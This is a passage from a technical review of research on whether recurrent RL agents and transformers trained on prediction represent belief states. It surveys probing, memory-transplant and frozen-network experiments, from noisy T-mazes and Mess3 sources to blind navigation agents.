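Lambrechts and colleagues also added one or four variables that drifted at random and had no effect on the reward, and gave the agent noisy observations of them. During training, the recurrent state generally lost information about these variables while it gained information about the relevant ones. The exception was the BRC cell in the T-maze, which kept its information about the irrelevant variables and, when there were four of them, failed to learn the task well.

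### What the correlation leaves open

The correlations pool measurements from all of training, and almost anything that improves with training will correlate with return. For individual cell types, the linear correlation ranges from 0.29 to 0.93.

Part of the correlation could also come from the histories used to measure information. At each point in training, the main experiments used histories that the current agent produced. An agent that keeps bumping into walls near the start visits few positions, so there is little to know about its position, and it also earns little. In an extra experiment with the GRU, Lambrechts and colleagues measured information in the same network on histories from a fully random policy, which stays the same throughout training. The information still rose, so at least some of the increase comes from changes in the network.

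The network seems to discard information about irrelevant variables as it trains. Shorter episodes could also reduce this information, because a better agent finishes sooner, which gives the drifting variables less time to spread out and leaves less to know about them. But the information kept falling long after the agent had reached the optimal policy, when its episodes had little room to get shorter.

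Lambrechts and colleagues never intervened on the recurrent state. They didn't need to for the sign in the T-maze, because an agent that reliably turns the right way at a junction that always looks the same must be using its memory of the sign. It is unclear whether agents use the rest of the information in the recurrent state, and in what form. A Mountain Hike agent might act on its single best guess about its direction, or on a running summary of recent altitude changes. Either would share a lot of information with the belief without being a probability distribution. To tell these apart from a belief, a researcher could make the encoded belief less certain without changing the most likely direction, and see whether the agent becomes more cautious.

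### Agents that must work out which task they face

In meta-learning experiments, the hidden variable is which task the agent faces. The task changes from trial to trial while the weights stay fixed, so the agent has to learn about the task through its recurrent state. Some tasks are simple enough for researchers to write down the Bayes-optimal agent. For example, with a slot machine that has an unknown chance of paying out, that agent only needs to count wins and losses.

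*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik et al., 2020) compared trained recurrent agents with Bayes-optimal ones. According to Lambrechts and colleagues, the paper found that the agent's recurrent state and the optimal agent's summary of the history could each be mapped to the other with little error. This is stronger evidence of belief tracking than high mutual information, which even a scrambled encoding can produce. But it doesn't show which features of the recurrent state drive the agent's choices.

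Alver and Precup tested for beliefs by comparing the behaviour of two trained agents. The ordinary agent keeps its recurrent state from one episode to the next within a trial. They reset the second agent's recurrent state between episodes, but told it which task it was in from the second episode on. They reasoned that if the two agents perform alike, what the ordinary agent carries across episodes must be a belief about the task.

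In Alver and Precup's first environment, one of two levers always gives a reward of 1 and the other never gives any. Both agents pulled a random lever in the first episode and the rewarding lever in the remaining nine, for an average total reward of 9.5. In the second environment, the goal is at the left or right end of a corridor. Both agents searched for it in the first episode and went straight to it in the second. Alver and Precup conclude that the recurrent state acts as a belief state.

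That conclusion is too strong for these tasks. A single pull reveals which lever gives a reward, so after the first episode an ideal belief is always 0 or 1. The agent could therefore achieve the matching scores by remembering one bit, even if it couldn't represent being 80% sure. A version in which the good lever gives a reward only most of the time would distinguish these possibilities, because the agent would have to combine evidence from several pulls.

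Alver and Precup also use their account to explain other researchers' results. Humplik and colleagues found that giving a recurrent agent the output of a separate belief network did not change its final behaviour, which makes sense if the agent already had an equivalent estimate. Another group trained a simulated ant robot to walk forward and found that it could not adapt to walking backward. Alver and Precup attribute this to the agent's state estimator, because training had never required it to account for that task.

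### Random networks that remember

All of these studies look for the belief in the state of a trained recurrent network. *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?* (Wang, He and Jin, 2026) tested whether that training is necessary. They set the weights of the recurrent units at random, froze them, and trained only the layers around them.

The idea comes from reservoir computing, in which a fixed random recurrent network (the reservoir) turns a sequence of inputs into a changing vector, and a trained readout extracts whatever the task requires. One of the units Wang and colleagues froze, the linear recurrent unit or LRU, works like this:

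h_t = Λh_{t−1} + Bo_t

Here o_t is the input, B is a fixed matrix, and Λ multiplies each coordinate of the old state by its own fixed number, whose size is below 1. Writing out the earlier steps gives

h_t = Bo_t + ΛBo_{t−1} + Λ²Bo_{t−2} + …

so every past input leaves a trace, and the traces fade at different rates in different coordinates. The readout can compare the coordinates to work out what happened when.

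Two untrained memory coordinates are enough to recover the belief in a short version of the noisy T-maze, where each cue is right 80% of the time. An "up" cue is coded as +1 and a "down" cue as −1. At each step, the coordinates keep 0.9 and 0.5 of their old values and add the new cue, so after cues c₁ and c₂ they contain 0.9c₁ + c₂ and 0.5c₁ + c₂. Taking 1.25 times the first minus 0.25 times the second gives c₁ + c₂, the number of up cues minus the number of down cues. Multiplying this by log 4 gives the log odds that the reward is up. A trained readout can therefore compute the correct belief from an untrained memory. If the junction comes several steps later, both traces will have faded further and the readout will need different weights, so a real reservoir uses many more coordinates.

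Wang and colleagues compared frozen and trained versions of the LRU and the GRU. In their recall test, the agent sees a one-bit cue, then a long run of blank observations, and then has to report the cue. They also measured average returns on memory puzzles and control tasks (POPGym), on simulated bodies whose positions or velocities the agent can't see, and on games where the agent sees only part of the board at a time.

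| Test | Trained LRU | Frozen LRU | Trained GRU | Frozen GRU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest delay with perfect recall, in steps | 512 | 256 | 128 | 128 |
| POPGym, 18 settings | 0.458 | 0.464 | 0.435 | 0.386 |
| Simulated bodies, 7 settings | 831.9 | 791.8 | 842.8 | 772.9 |
| Visual games, 4 tasks | 0.624 | 0.694 | 0.676 | 0.643 |

The averages slightly overstate how well the frozen networks perform, because some settings hardly test memory. On all three versions of a card-guessing task, a network with no memory scored about 0.50, the same as every recurrent agent. On the hardest version of a pole-balancing task, where memory helps a lot, freezing the GRU reduced its return from 1.00 to 0.70.

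Training still shaped the layer that feeds observations into the first frozen recurrent unit, so it could influence what entered the memory. It also shaped the "mixer" layers after each unit. When Wang and colleagues froze the mixers too, the LRU agent's POPGym score fell from 0.464 to 0.392. Their benchmarks may also favor recall over gradually accumulating evidence. Wang and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Mochizuki-Freeman, Maini and Tiganj in which agents with frozen recurrent networks failed at accumulating evidence and at counting, skills an agent needs when its cues are noisy.

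Wang and colleagues' results bear on where an agent computes beliefs, although they did not measure beliefs directly. If an agent with a frozen network succeeds at a task that requires estimating a hidden variable, its recurrent units may store only traces of past events, and the trained layers after them may recompute the estimate at every step. A probe trained on the recurrent state could then compute the belief from those traces, as the later layers do, even if the recurrent units never computed it.

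Given these results, the high information about the belief in the Lambrechts study doesn't show that the network learned to carry out the Bayesian update step by step in its recurrent state. The rise in information during training is better evidence that learning adds something. A direct test would train the same linear probe on the recurrent states and later layers of both trained and frozen agents. If the probe could easily read the belief from the trained agent's recurrent state, but only from the later layers of the frozen agent, training would have moved the computation into the recurrence.

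### What a small memory keeps

A random reservoir stores whatever reaches it, whereas a trained memory can be more selective and must be when it is too small to hold everything. The clearest experiments on this selectivity use models trained by imitation or prediction instead of reward, so they are better evidence of what trained memories can do than of what reward alone produces.

*ELMUR* (Cherepanov, Kovalev and Panov, 2025) presents a transformer that attends to a short window of recent steps and carries older information in a few memory slots at each layer. After each window, it writes to one slot, filling empty slots first and then blending new content into the least recently updated one. With a window of 10 steps, it solved T-mazes with corridors of up to a million steps.

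They examined this memory in a task where a robot arm sees a colored cube, the cube disappears, and the arm later has to pick the cube of the same color from three. They trained probes to read the color from the memory at different steps. Before the model had seen anything, the probes were 33% accurate, which is chance. By step 5, when the cube was gone, the probe on the first layer was 100% accurate. At step 10, when the arm had to choose, so were the probes on the first three of the four layers, and they remained so at step 20. Other measurements suggest that the model wrote the color into one memory slot and then did not change that slot.

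Cherepanov and colleagues call this strong causal evidence that the model uses its memory. The probes alone can't support that, since none of them changes the stored color. They also analyzed only successful episodes, which excludes failures where the memory might have been right but the action wrong. The claim would be much stronger if they replaced a "red" memory with a "green" one from another episode and the arm then reached for the green cube. Because they probed only for color, their results show that the memory retains it but reveal little about what the memory discards.

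Park and Yang (2026) tested selection more directly in *When Less Memory Helps*, using RWKV-7, a recurrent language model with a fixed-size memory. They trained small versions from scratch on lists of random key–value records. Before each list, the model saw a cue naming one key, and afterward it had to give the value for that key or a different one. With 1,024 records, a four-layer model recalled 95% of the cued values but only 7.5% of the others.

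The models relied on the cue when their memory was too small to do without it. With 128 records, the cue added 77 percentage points to recall for the smallest model, 28 for one twice as wide, and almost nothing for one four times as wide. The widest model never really learned to use the cue when its training lists had at most 512 records, but it did when they had up to 1,024. Each of these results comes from a single training run.

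Park and Yang also intervened on the model by transplanting the first layer's recurrent state from just after the cue into a run that had received no cue. The model then recalled the cued record. Transplanting the states of the other three layers had no effect, and neither did transplanting a first-layer state for the wrong key. In a cued run, replacing the first layer's state with one from an uncued run made recall fail. The first layer evidently holds the cue, and the layers above use it to decide what to store. This is good evidence that the model uses this information, but the information is a memory of what it will need and involves no uncertainty.

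Models trained on ordinary text were much less selective. Telling a 13-billion-parameter RWKV-7 to remember a person raised its recall of that person's details by 46 points, but telling it to ignore the person also raised recall, by 35 points. It seems to have responded mostly to the repeated name rather than the instruction. Selective storage came from training on a task that rewarded it, and there is no reason to assume that a model without such training can do it.

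Tracking a belief requires updating memories as well as keeping them, because new evidence can make old ones wrong. *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in chained T-mazes where each new sign cancels the last. Classic recurrent agents did better than transformers and agents with more structured memories. The transformers often failed at anything beyond simple retention, and the agents with structured memories succeeded only under narrow conditions. The result fits the idea that learned forgetting is useful. But each sign is fully reliable, so the agent only has to replace the old sign with the new one, which would be a mistake with noisy cues. If each cue is right 80% of the time, an agent that keeps only the last cue favors "down" after "up, up, down", while the correct belief is 80%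 "up".

### What an agent's choices reveal about its model

A more theoretical argument uses what an agent can do to infer what it must have learned. In 2025, Richens and colleagues proved that an agent that performs well on a wide enough range of goals contains a world model, meaning that one could reconstruct the environment's transition probabilities from the agent's choices. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) restates and extends the theorem.

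The original version assumes a fully observable environment with finitely many states, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent accepts goals such as "reach state s, take action a there, and land in s′ next". A goal of depth n chains n such requirements. For every goal of depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

To extract P, the probability that action a in state s leads to s′, a questioner offers the agent two bets, and the agent chooses one with its first action. "Left" wins if at most k of the agent's next 100 attempts at a in s lead to s′, and "right" wins if more than k do. A capable agent picks the bet it is more likely to win, so the questioner can raise k until the agent switches.

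Suppose the action is a robot's move east, which works 90% of the time. The chance of more than 89 successes in 100 attempts is 0.58, and the chance of more than 90 is 0.45. A perfect agent therefore switches to "at most k" when k reaches 90, and the questioner concludes that P is about 90/100. Repeating this for every state, action and outcome gives the whole transition model. For an agent that doesn't randomize, the theorem limits the error in each estimate to

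√(2P(1−P) / ((n−1)(1−δ)))

A hundred attempts correspond to a depth of 201, so the error for a perfect agent in this example is at most 0.03.

Cifuentes extends the result to agents that choose at random and to partially observable environments, provided δ is below one half. The proof for partial observability uses an odd strategy in which the agent moves at random forever after its first action. Since there is no time limit, the agent will eventually have made its 100 attempts, even if it never knows when it is in state s. Its chance of winning each bet is as good as if it could see everything, and it still has to know P to choose the right bet at the start.

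The theorem therefore holds even in an environment where every state looks the same. Cifuentes finds this counterintuitive and explains that the goals refer to the true states, so an agent can achieve a goal without knowing that it has. If the goals referred to observations instead, an optimal agent might not need to know the underlying world at all. A penalty for taking too long could also make the result false.

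The extension covers partial observability, but it doesn't support the idea that agents track beliefs. The questioner recovers the rule for how the environment changes (T in a POMDP), whereas a belief state is an estimate of the environment's current state. The agent in the proof ignores every observation after its first move, so it doesn't need a belief about where it is. The theorem also doesn't apply to the agents in the T-maze and Mountain Hike experiments, because each learned to pursue a single goal.

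The theorem also does not show that an agent's activations contain a model. In the extraction procedure, the questioner asks about every transition and assembles a model using only the agent's choices. Two agents that always make the same choices therefore yield the same model, even if one simulates the environment and the other looks up its answers in a table. The transition probabilities might lie along a direction that a linear probe could find, or they might be spread across the weights and affect the activations only when the agent needs them for a particular goal.

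## Do transformers trained to predict text form belief states?

Language models are first trained to predict the next token, and only later, if at all, to earn reward. A model that predicts text does not observe the circumstances that produced it, such as who was writing or what had just happened, so those circumstances are hidden variables too. If the text comes from a simple artificial source, a researcher can compute what an ideal predictor would believe about the source after every token and look for those beliefs in a transformer's residual stream. Researchers have found them, at least approximately, in several small transformers. There is much less evidence for models trained on natural language.

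### What an ideal predictor has to track

A hidden Markov model is a source that moves at random among a set of states and emits a token at each move. A predictor sees the tokens but not the states. For each token x there is a matrix T^(x), whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that the source, when in state i, moves to state j and emits x. If the row vector η holds the probabilities the predictor currently gives to the states, its belief after seeing x is

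η′ = ηT^(x) / (ηT^(x)**1**)

where **1** is a column of ones, so the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1. This is the belief update of a POMDP without the actions.

Shai and colleagues predicted that a transformer trained on such tokens would represent η in its residual stream. The prediction is unusually specific because the matrices determine every belief that any token sequence can produce, so a researcher can plot the whole set before training the transformer.

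One of their examples is a source that repeats "0, 1, random bit" and may start at any of the three points in the cycle. Only seven beliefs are possible. Three of them agree about the next token and disagree about the one after it:

| Tokens seen | Belief about what comes next | Chance that the next token is 0 | Chance that the one after is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The 0, the 1 or the random bit, equally likely | 50% | 50% |
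| 1, 0 | The 0 or the 1, equally likely | 50% | 25% |
| 0, 1 | Certainly the random bit | 50% | 100% |

A model that kept only its next-token probabilities could not tell these three cases apart and would predict badly one step later. So training a model to predict one token at a time can still teach it about the more distant future. This argument is strongest for recurrent networks. A transformer can look back at earlier tokens, so Shai and colleagues treat the claim that transformers form belief states as a hypothesis rather than a theorem.

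### A fractal in a triangle

The main test used Mess3, a source with three states and three tokens, A, B and C. At each step the source stays in its state 90% of the time and moves to each of the other two 5% of the time. It then emits the token matching its current state 85% of the time and each of the other two tokens 7.5% of the time.

A predictor starts by assigning probability one third to each state. After an A its belief is 0.85, 0.075 and 0.075, and after a second A it is 0.97, 0.01 and 0.01. A followed by B gives 0.36, 0.59 and 0.05, while B followed by A gives 0.59, 0.36 and 0.05. The later token counts for more because the source may have changed state since the first. In the noisy T-maze, the order of the cues made no difference because the reward did not move.

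A belief over three states is a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. Each token maps the whole triangle onto a smaller one inside it, pulled toward that token's corner, and the next token shrinks the result again toward its own corner. The reachable beliefs so form a fractal made of smaller and smaller copies of the same pattern.

Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer on Mess3 sequences and fitted a linear regression from its final residual stream, a vector of 64 numbers, to the exact beliefs. The fitted points reproduced the fractal. A regression fitted on 20% of the sequences worked about as well on the other 80%. When the researchers shuffled the beliefs among the sequences, the regression put every point near the center of the triangle, so a regression cannot extract the fractal from just any 64 numbers.

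The match is close but may never become exact. In *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, Farrugia-Roberts (2026) trained 16 such transformers for ten times as long. The error in the decoded beliefs kept falling, roughly as a power of the number of training steps, and the prediction error fell too. In one run ten times longer still, the belief error stopped falling, rose somewhat and began to level off. A finite transformer can't express the Bayesian belief exactly, and Farrugia-Roberts suggests that training may settle on a nearby representation that the transformer can express.

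### More than the next token

Mess3 has a weakness as a test of belief states, because its next-token probabilities are a linear function of the beliefs. The probability that the next token is A equals 0.114 plus 0.659 times the belief in A's state, and the same holds for B and C. A model that represented only its next-token probabilities would therefore produce the same fractal at a smaller scale.

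A second source avoids this. It emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match, and repeats. An ideal predictor has 36 distinct beliefs about it, many of which give the same next-token probabilities. Shai and colleagues found that distances between the exact beliefs accounted for 95% of the variation in distances between the decoded beliefs (R² = 0.95). Distances between next-token probabilities accounted for only 31%. The model evidently keeps distinctions that it doesn't need for its next prediction.

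The regression worked only when it received the activations of all layers together, and it did badly on the final layer alone. The final layer only needs to produce the next-token prediction, so the model can drop distinctions that don't affect that prediction before the final layer. A probe on any single layer could easily miss a belief like this.

Ray, Riechers and Shai (2026), in *The Geometry of Nonergodic Composition*, used a hidden variable more like the ones that matter in real text. Each training sequence came from one of two Mess3 sources with different settings, and the sequences were unlabelled. The predictor has to infer both which source it is reading and what state that source is in, much as a reader infers both the kind of document and what is going on in it. The full belief varies in five dimensions, while the next-token probabilities vary in only two. A linear map from the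 trained network's activations recovered the full belief with an R² of about 0.985, against 0.45 for an untrained network.

### How attention manages without a running belief

A recurrent network can compute each belief from the previous one, but an attention layer processes all positions in parallel, so it has no earlier belief to start from. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) works out what such a layer could compute instead and checks the answer on one-layer transformers trained on Mess3.

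Attention adds up contributions from earlier tokens, and each contribution can depend only on the token at that position. The best belief of this form starts at π, which is one third for each state, and adds a separate correction for every token seen:

π + Σ_n (1 − 3x)^n (b_n − π)

Here b_n is the belief based only on the token n steps back, and x is the probability of moving to each of the other states. The source may have changed state since that token, so the correction shrinks by a factor of 1 − 3x with each step. Piotrowski and colleagues call the result a constrained belief.

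One of their settings has x = 0.15 and a 60% chance that a state emits its own token. In that case the probabilities for A's state are:

| Tokens seen | Constrained belief | Exact belief |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| A, A | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| A, B | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| A long run of As | 0.93 | 0.82 |

The sum is wrong because it gives every A full weight, although an A is less informative when the predictor already assigns it a high probability. With the original experiment's settings, two As would add up to 1.29, which can't be a probability because it is greater than 1.

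The trained transformers largely followed the formula. Their attention to a token depended almost entirely on how far back it was, and fell off at about the predicted rate. After the attention layer, the activations formed the fractal of the constrained beliefs, which looks quite different from the fractal of the exact beliefs. The next layer, which works on each position separately, transformed the first fractal into the second. Piotrowski and colleagues don't have a full explanation of that last step, and the fit for the attention layer gets gradually worse when the tokens are very informative.

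Their theory also predicted that a transformer with one attention head would fail when x is above one third. The source then usually leaves its state at each step, so 1 − 3x is negative and a token's correction should change sign with every step back. A single head can't reproduce this because attention weights can't be negative. As predicted, a transformer with one head learned an incomplete version of the beliefs and predicted worse, while one with two heads, whose contributions can have opposite signs, learned them properly.

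In a one-layer transformer, each position computes its belief separately from the tokens, so editing the belief at one position would change the prediction there but not affect the next position. In a recurrent network, the same edit to the state would carry forward. In a deeper transformer, later layers at subsequent positions could use the edited belief, but they could equally well bypass it.

### Is it the training, or just the tokens?

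*Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) trained 15 transformers until their predictions were almost as good as an ideal predictor's. Linear probes then recovered the exact beliefs with an R² of 0.93 on the easy sources, 0.85 on the medium ones and 0.78 on the hard ones. But probes on untrained transformers did about as well, and probes given only the last four tokens did about as well on the easy sources and clearly better on the medium and hard ones.

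If old tokens soon stop affecting the belief, the last few tokens nearly determine it, and even an untrained network retains those. The gap between trained and untrained networks is much larger in the two-source experiment, probably because telling the sources apart can take evidence from dozens of tokens.

Some trained transformers may rely on a short window of recent tokens. In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a one-layer transformer on a three-state source. It attended mostly to a few recent tokens, and its output weights almost exactly matched those of the best linear predictor based on the last eight. A short window is a good substitute for a belief state as long as nothing important happened before it. An agent may need an observation from hundreds of steps earlier, so the useful tests are those in which a short window fails.

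### Several hidden variables at once

An agent is usually uncertain about several things at once. Five hidden variables with three possible values each have 3⁵ = 243 combinations, so a belief over all of them has 242 free numbers. If the variables are independent given what the agent has observed, five separate beliefs with two free numbers each, 10 in total, contain the same information.

Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, tested which form a transformer learns. They ran five hidden processes and combined their outputs into a single token from a vocabulary of 432, so that nothing in the text revealed that there were five. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the residual stream. Each process had its own subspace of about two dimensions, nearly at right angles to the others. A transformer four times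 as wide, with ample room for all 242 dimensions, gave similar results.

They then replaced a share of the tokens with random ones. This makes the five beliefs interdependent, because a token that is implausible for one process is probably noise and so carries no information about the other four. Representing the beliefs separately therefore loses information, but the transformers still learned to do so within a few hundred training steps. With heavy noise, their representations later expanded into more dimensions and recovered the lost information, while with light noise they kept the beliefs separate. Recurrent networks also tended to learn separate beliefs, but less consistently.

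This is encouraging for interpretability because a researcher could look for one hidden variable without modeling all the others, and perhaps change one belief without changing the rest. But the model's separate beliefs could miss an important connection. For example, an agent might correctly represent "the guard is awake" and "the alarm is on" but not represent that the two usually go together.

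Two of the five processes had compact descriptions whose coordinates are not probabilities. In a 2025 overview, Simplex, the research organization where several of these researchers work, reports that networks use such descriptions when they are the smallest that allow good prediction. A network therefore learns a summary of the past that is good for prediction, and this summary is a probability distribution over nameable states only when that is the most compact summary for the source.

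### A hidden variable planted in ordinary text

Nobody can write down the hidden Markov model behind English, so there is no exact belief to compare with a language model's activations. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) avoided this problem by adding a hidden variable to text that a language model wrote.

The teacher, the model that wrote the text, was Gemma 2 with two billion parameters. Jerpelea picked eight unrelated directions in its activations using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into thousands of directions, only a few of them active at a time. Jerpelea steered the teacher along one of the eight as it wrote each token. From one token to the next, the steering direction stayed the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise moved to one of its two neighbors on a ring, so it lasted about 20 tokens on average. The text looks more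 or less ordinary, but the steering direction, a hidden variable with eight values, affects every word.

A transformer with 110 million parameters, the student, then learned from scratch to predict 400,000 of these documents. Its beliefs can be compared with an exact standard, the beliefs of an ideal observer that knows the ring and how likely the teacher is to write each token under each of the eight directions, and that applies Bayes' rule at every token.

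| Reader of the ring documents | R² with the ideal observer's belief | Names the active value correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal observer | 1 | 76% |
| Student trained on the ring text | 0.49 | 58% |
| Control trained on text with jumps to any value | 0.41 | 52% |

Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The student got three quarters of the way to the ideal observer's accuracy without access to the teacher. Another control, trained on text with no steering, had a low R² but still identified the value more often than chance, because the eight directions also occur in normal text.

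The control model in the table was trained on text that used the same eight directions for equally long stretches, but at each switch the variable jumped to any of the other seven values with equal probability. Training therefore encouraged the model to learn what text written under each value looks like, but gave it no information about the ring. The probe still reaches an R² of 0.41 on this model, which means that most of what it finds in the student comes from recognizing the current value after enough tokens written under it. Only the remaining 0.08 can come from having learned how the variable moves.

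That knowledge is useful just after a switch. Suppose the variable has been at value 3 and the new text fits 4 and 7 equally well. A reader who knows the ring structure should favor 4, since the variable can't jump from 3 to 7, but the control provides no basis for preferring either.

The student might also have scored higher simply because the test documents came from its own kind of text, making the eight values easier for it to recognize. To check this, Jerpelea repeated the test on the first dwell alone, the part of each document before the variable first switches. The ring is of little help there because there is no previous value to reason from. The student and the control scored the same. The student's advantage thus comes from the parts of the documents where the ring matters, as expected if the student combines its earlier belief with the new evidence.

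The student's representation of the eight values supports the same conclusion. Jerpelea averaged its activations for each value and looked for a plane in which the eight averages lie on a circle. This test again used only first dwells, because after a switch, lingering traces of the previous value, which is always a neighbor, could produce a circle on their own. The true order of the ring fitted best out of 2,520 possible orders, but it did not stand out in either control.

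So the student learned how the hidden variable moves, but this has only a small effect on its decoded beliefs. Jerpelea made no interventions and used only one kind of ring and one teacher. The experiment can't show whether natural text contains hidden variables this tidy, because Jerpelea added this one.

### Beliefs in pretrained language models

Pretrained models can at least be given artificial data in their prompts. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 lists of numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next number had roughly the right mean and spread. When the mean jumped from 300 to 700, the predictions shifted quickly, but they became too spread out and took about 300 tokens to narrow again. This resembles temporary uncertainty about which distribution the numbers came from.

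Activations for different means lay along a curve. When Sarfati and colleagues steered the model in a straight line from a mean of 300 toward 700, aiming for 500, its predictions centered on 500 but had far too wide a spread. Steering along the curve kept the spread much closer to the correct value. Editing a belief by adding a probe's direction is likely to have similar side effects. The experiment is weaker evidence about belief in the strict sense, because the labels were the true mean and spread rather than a distribution over their possible values, and the predictions that the edits changed were also the evidence that the edits had worked.

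Dai and colleagues gave 12 pretrained models sequences from 75 hidden Markov models. With long enough prompts, the pretrained models' predictions were usually close to ideal, but no single algorithm matched these predictions across all sources and prompt lengths. Belief updating was one of three kinds of algorithm that remained plausible. Intervening on a few main directions in the activations changed the predictions, so the models use the information in those directions. Earlier layers held similar information that the later computation bypassed.

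In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched one layer of the nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model for beliefs about natural text, without knowing in advance what they would be about. Levinson grouped related sparse autoencoder directions and kept 13 groups whose combined activity filled a triangle or a tetrahedron, the shape a belief over three or four states would have. If a position inside the shape encodes a mixture of states, it should predict the next token better than any single direction in the group. It did for at least some of the text in 5 of the 13 groups, and in none of three groups assembled at random.

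This is weak evidence. Even if random groups passed as often as the real ones, all three random groups would fail about a quarter of the time. A position in a triangle also has two coordinates, so it may do better than a single direction just because it carries more information. Steering toward a corner worked about as well in the random groups as in most of the real ones. The best candidate seems to concern whether the text is in the first, second or third person, and even there the second-person corner was hard to identify. Levinson calls the findings preliminary and says confirming them would require text where the hidden variable is known.

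### From predicting to acting

All these models predict but do not act, and their predictions do not affect the sources that generate their input. Several conditions must hold before the results apply to an agent.

The model must treat its own actions differently from what it observes. Suppose it learned from transcripts of people walking the T-maze who could see where the reward was. In those transcripts, an upward turn at the junction is strong evidence that the reward is up. Now the model walks the maze itself and has seen one cue pointing each way, so it should assign probability 0.5 to the reward being up. As soon as it writes "turn up", the belief that best fits its training jumps toward 1, although it has received no new information about the reward. A POMDP's belief update avoids this mistake because it doesn't treat the agent's choice of action as evidence about the reward's location.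 Training encourages a predictor to learn the same rule only if the agents in its transcripts had no more information than the model has, or if further training penalizes the mistake.

In poker, the linear link between belief and prediction that *Emergent World Beliefs* describes assumes that the policy, the rule by which the agent chooses its actions, is fixed. The state must then include whatever the players remember, since a player who acts on memory can behave differently with the same cards on the table. If training changes the policy, the same belief leads to different predictions, and a probe that partly relied on those predictions may stop working.

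Training on reward can also change which beliefs a model keeps. Training on prediction encourages a model to track anything that affects later tokens, whereas the recurrent agents in the Lambrechts study tended to lose information about variables that had no effect on their reward. A probe fitted to a pretrained model therefore needs to be checked again after the model has been trained as an agent.

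Above all, the agent has to act on the belief. The noisy T-maze, written as text with an option to give up some reward for another cue, would test this fairly. A researcher could train a transformer on it, find where the model represents the belief of 0.94 after two "up" cues, change that belief to 0.5, and see whether the model now chooses to get another cue.

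## What do navigation agents remember about the places they move through?

The layout of an unfamiliar building is a hidden variable for an agent whose camera shows one room at a time, so the agent has to remember or infer the rest. Engineers have traditionally given robots an explicit map to fill in, but some recent agents navigate well with only a general-purpose recurrent network trained to maximize reward. Does such a network build something like a map in its recurrent state?

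### Agents that feel their way

In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) made the question easier to study by removing sight. They trained blind agents to reach a point such as "5 meters north and 2 meters west of the start" in virtual copies of real houses. Each agent is an LSTM that receives the goal's coordinates, its own position and heading relative to the start, and its previous action. It can move forward 0.25 meters, turn 10 degrees left or right, or stop. It has no sensor for walls or collisions.

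The agent always knows exactly where it is, so the main thing hidden from it is where the obstacles are. It can detect a wall only by trying to move forward and finding that its position has not changed as expected. During training, it earns reward for reducing the walking distance to the goal, which the simulator computes from the true floor plan. The reward therefore reflects the layout of the training houses, but the agent receives no reward during testing.

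In houses it had never entered, the blind agent stopped within 0.2 meters of the goal in 95.1% of episodes, about as often as an earlier agent with a depth camera (94.0%). Its routes were less direct, with an average path efficiency of 62.9%, compared with 83.0% for the agent with the camera. Path efficiency is the length of the shortest route divided by the length of the route taken, with failures counted as zero. A hand-written algorithm that heads for the goal and follows any wall it hits averaged only 46%, even when it was given the direction to turn at each wall.

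The blind agent spends most of its time near walls. A version trained in a single house with fixed coordinates learned the shortest paths instead, but never reached the goal in a new house. The agent seems to learn to follow walls when it can't know the layout in advance.

A linear probe on the agent's recurrent state detected with 98% accuracy whether the last action had caused a collision, and 10 of the state's 3,072 numbers were enough for 96%. Wijmans and colleagues compare this with 50% for guessing, but turning on the spot never causes a collision, so the task is easier than that baseline suggests. The agent still has to compare its new position with its previous one to tell a blocked step from a free one, and the probe shows that it does.

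To test how far back the agent's memory matters, the researchers rebuilt its recurrent state at every step from only the last k observations. With k = 1 the agent almost never reached the goal, and its performance kept rising until k was about 1,000, which covers 89 meters of travel on average. This is good evidence that the agent uses its memory of earlier steps, because restricting that memory directly made its behaviour worse. The exact figure is less certain, since the agent had never experienced such a cutoff in training. Agents trained with a fixed limit did better at that limit, but even with 256 steps, the longest limit that was feasible to train, they did worse than an agent with unlimited memory.

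### Transplanting the memory

The cutoff experiment shows that old information matters but doesn't identify that information. Wijmans and colleagues therefore let one agent walk from a start S to a target T, copied its final recurrent state into a second blind agent at S, and sent that agent to T. The second agent had the same design but its own weights, and they trained it to navigate starting with a transplanted memory. Its path efficiency was 85.0%, compared with the first agent's 62.9%.

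Only part of this 22-point improvement comes from the memory. In one control, the second agent started with an empty memory. In the other, it received the memory of an untrained network that the researchers had led along the first agent's route, because even a random recurrent network retains traces of its inputs. The second agent scored about the same in both controls, and about 13 points higher with the trained agent's memory. About three of the remaining nine points arise because the second agent never attempts the 5% of episodes that the first agent failed; excluding those episodes would raise the first agent's own score to about 66%. The source of the other six points is unclear.

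The transplanted memory was just as useful when the second agent had to go from T back to S. A record of where the open floor lies would help in both directions, whereas a list of the first agent's actions would be little help on the way back. Second agents often completed trips of up to 5 meters with their position sensor switched off, using only the transplanted memory and their own previous actions.

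The second agent saved distance mainly by leaving out detours. In 62% of 216 hand-labeled episodes, the first agent looped back on itself at least once, and these loops lasted about 100 steps on average. With the trained memory, the second agent cut out roughly twice as much of this looping as the controls did. It also left the first agent's path. In episodes where the first agent had been inefficient, the second was on average 0.32 meters from the nearest point of the old path on the way to T, and 0.55 meters on the way back to S. Wijmans and colleagues conclude that the memory includes inferences about floor the first agent never crossed. But these distances are only one or two forward steps, so the inferences may cover little more than shortcuts across corners.

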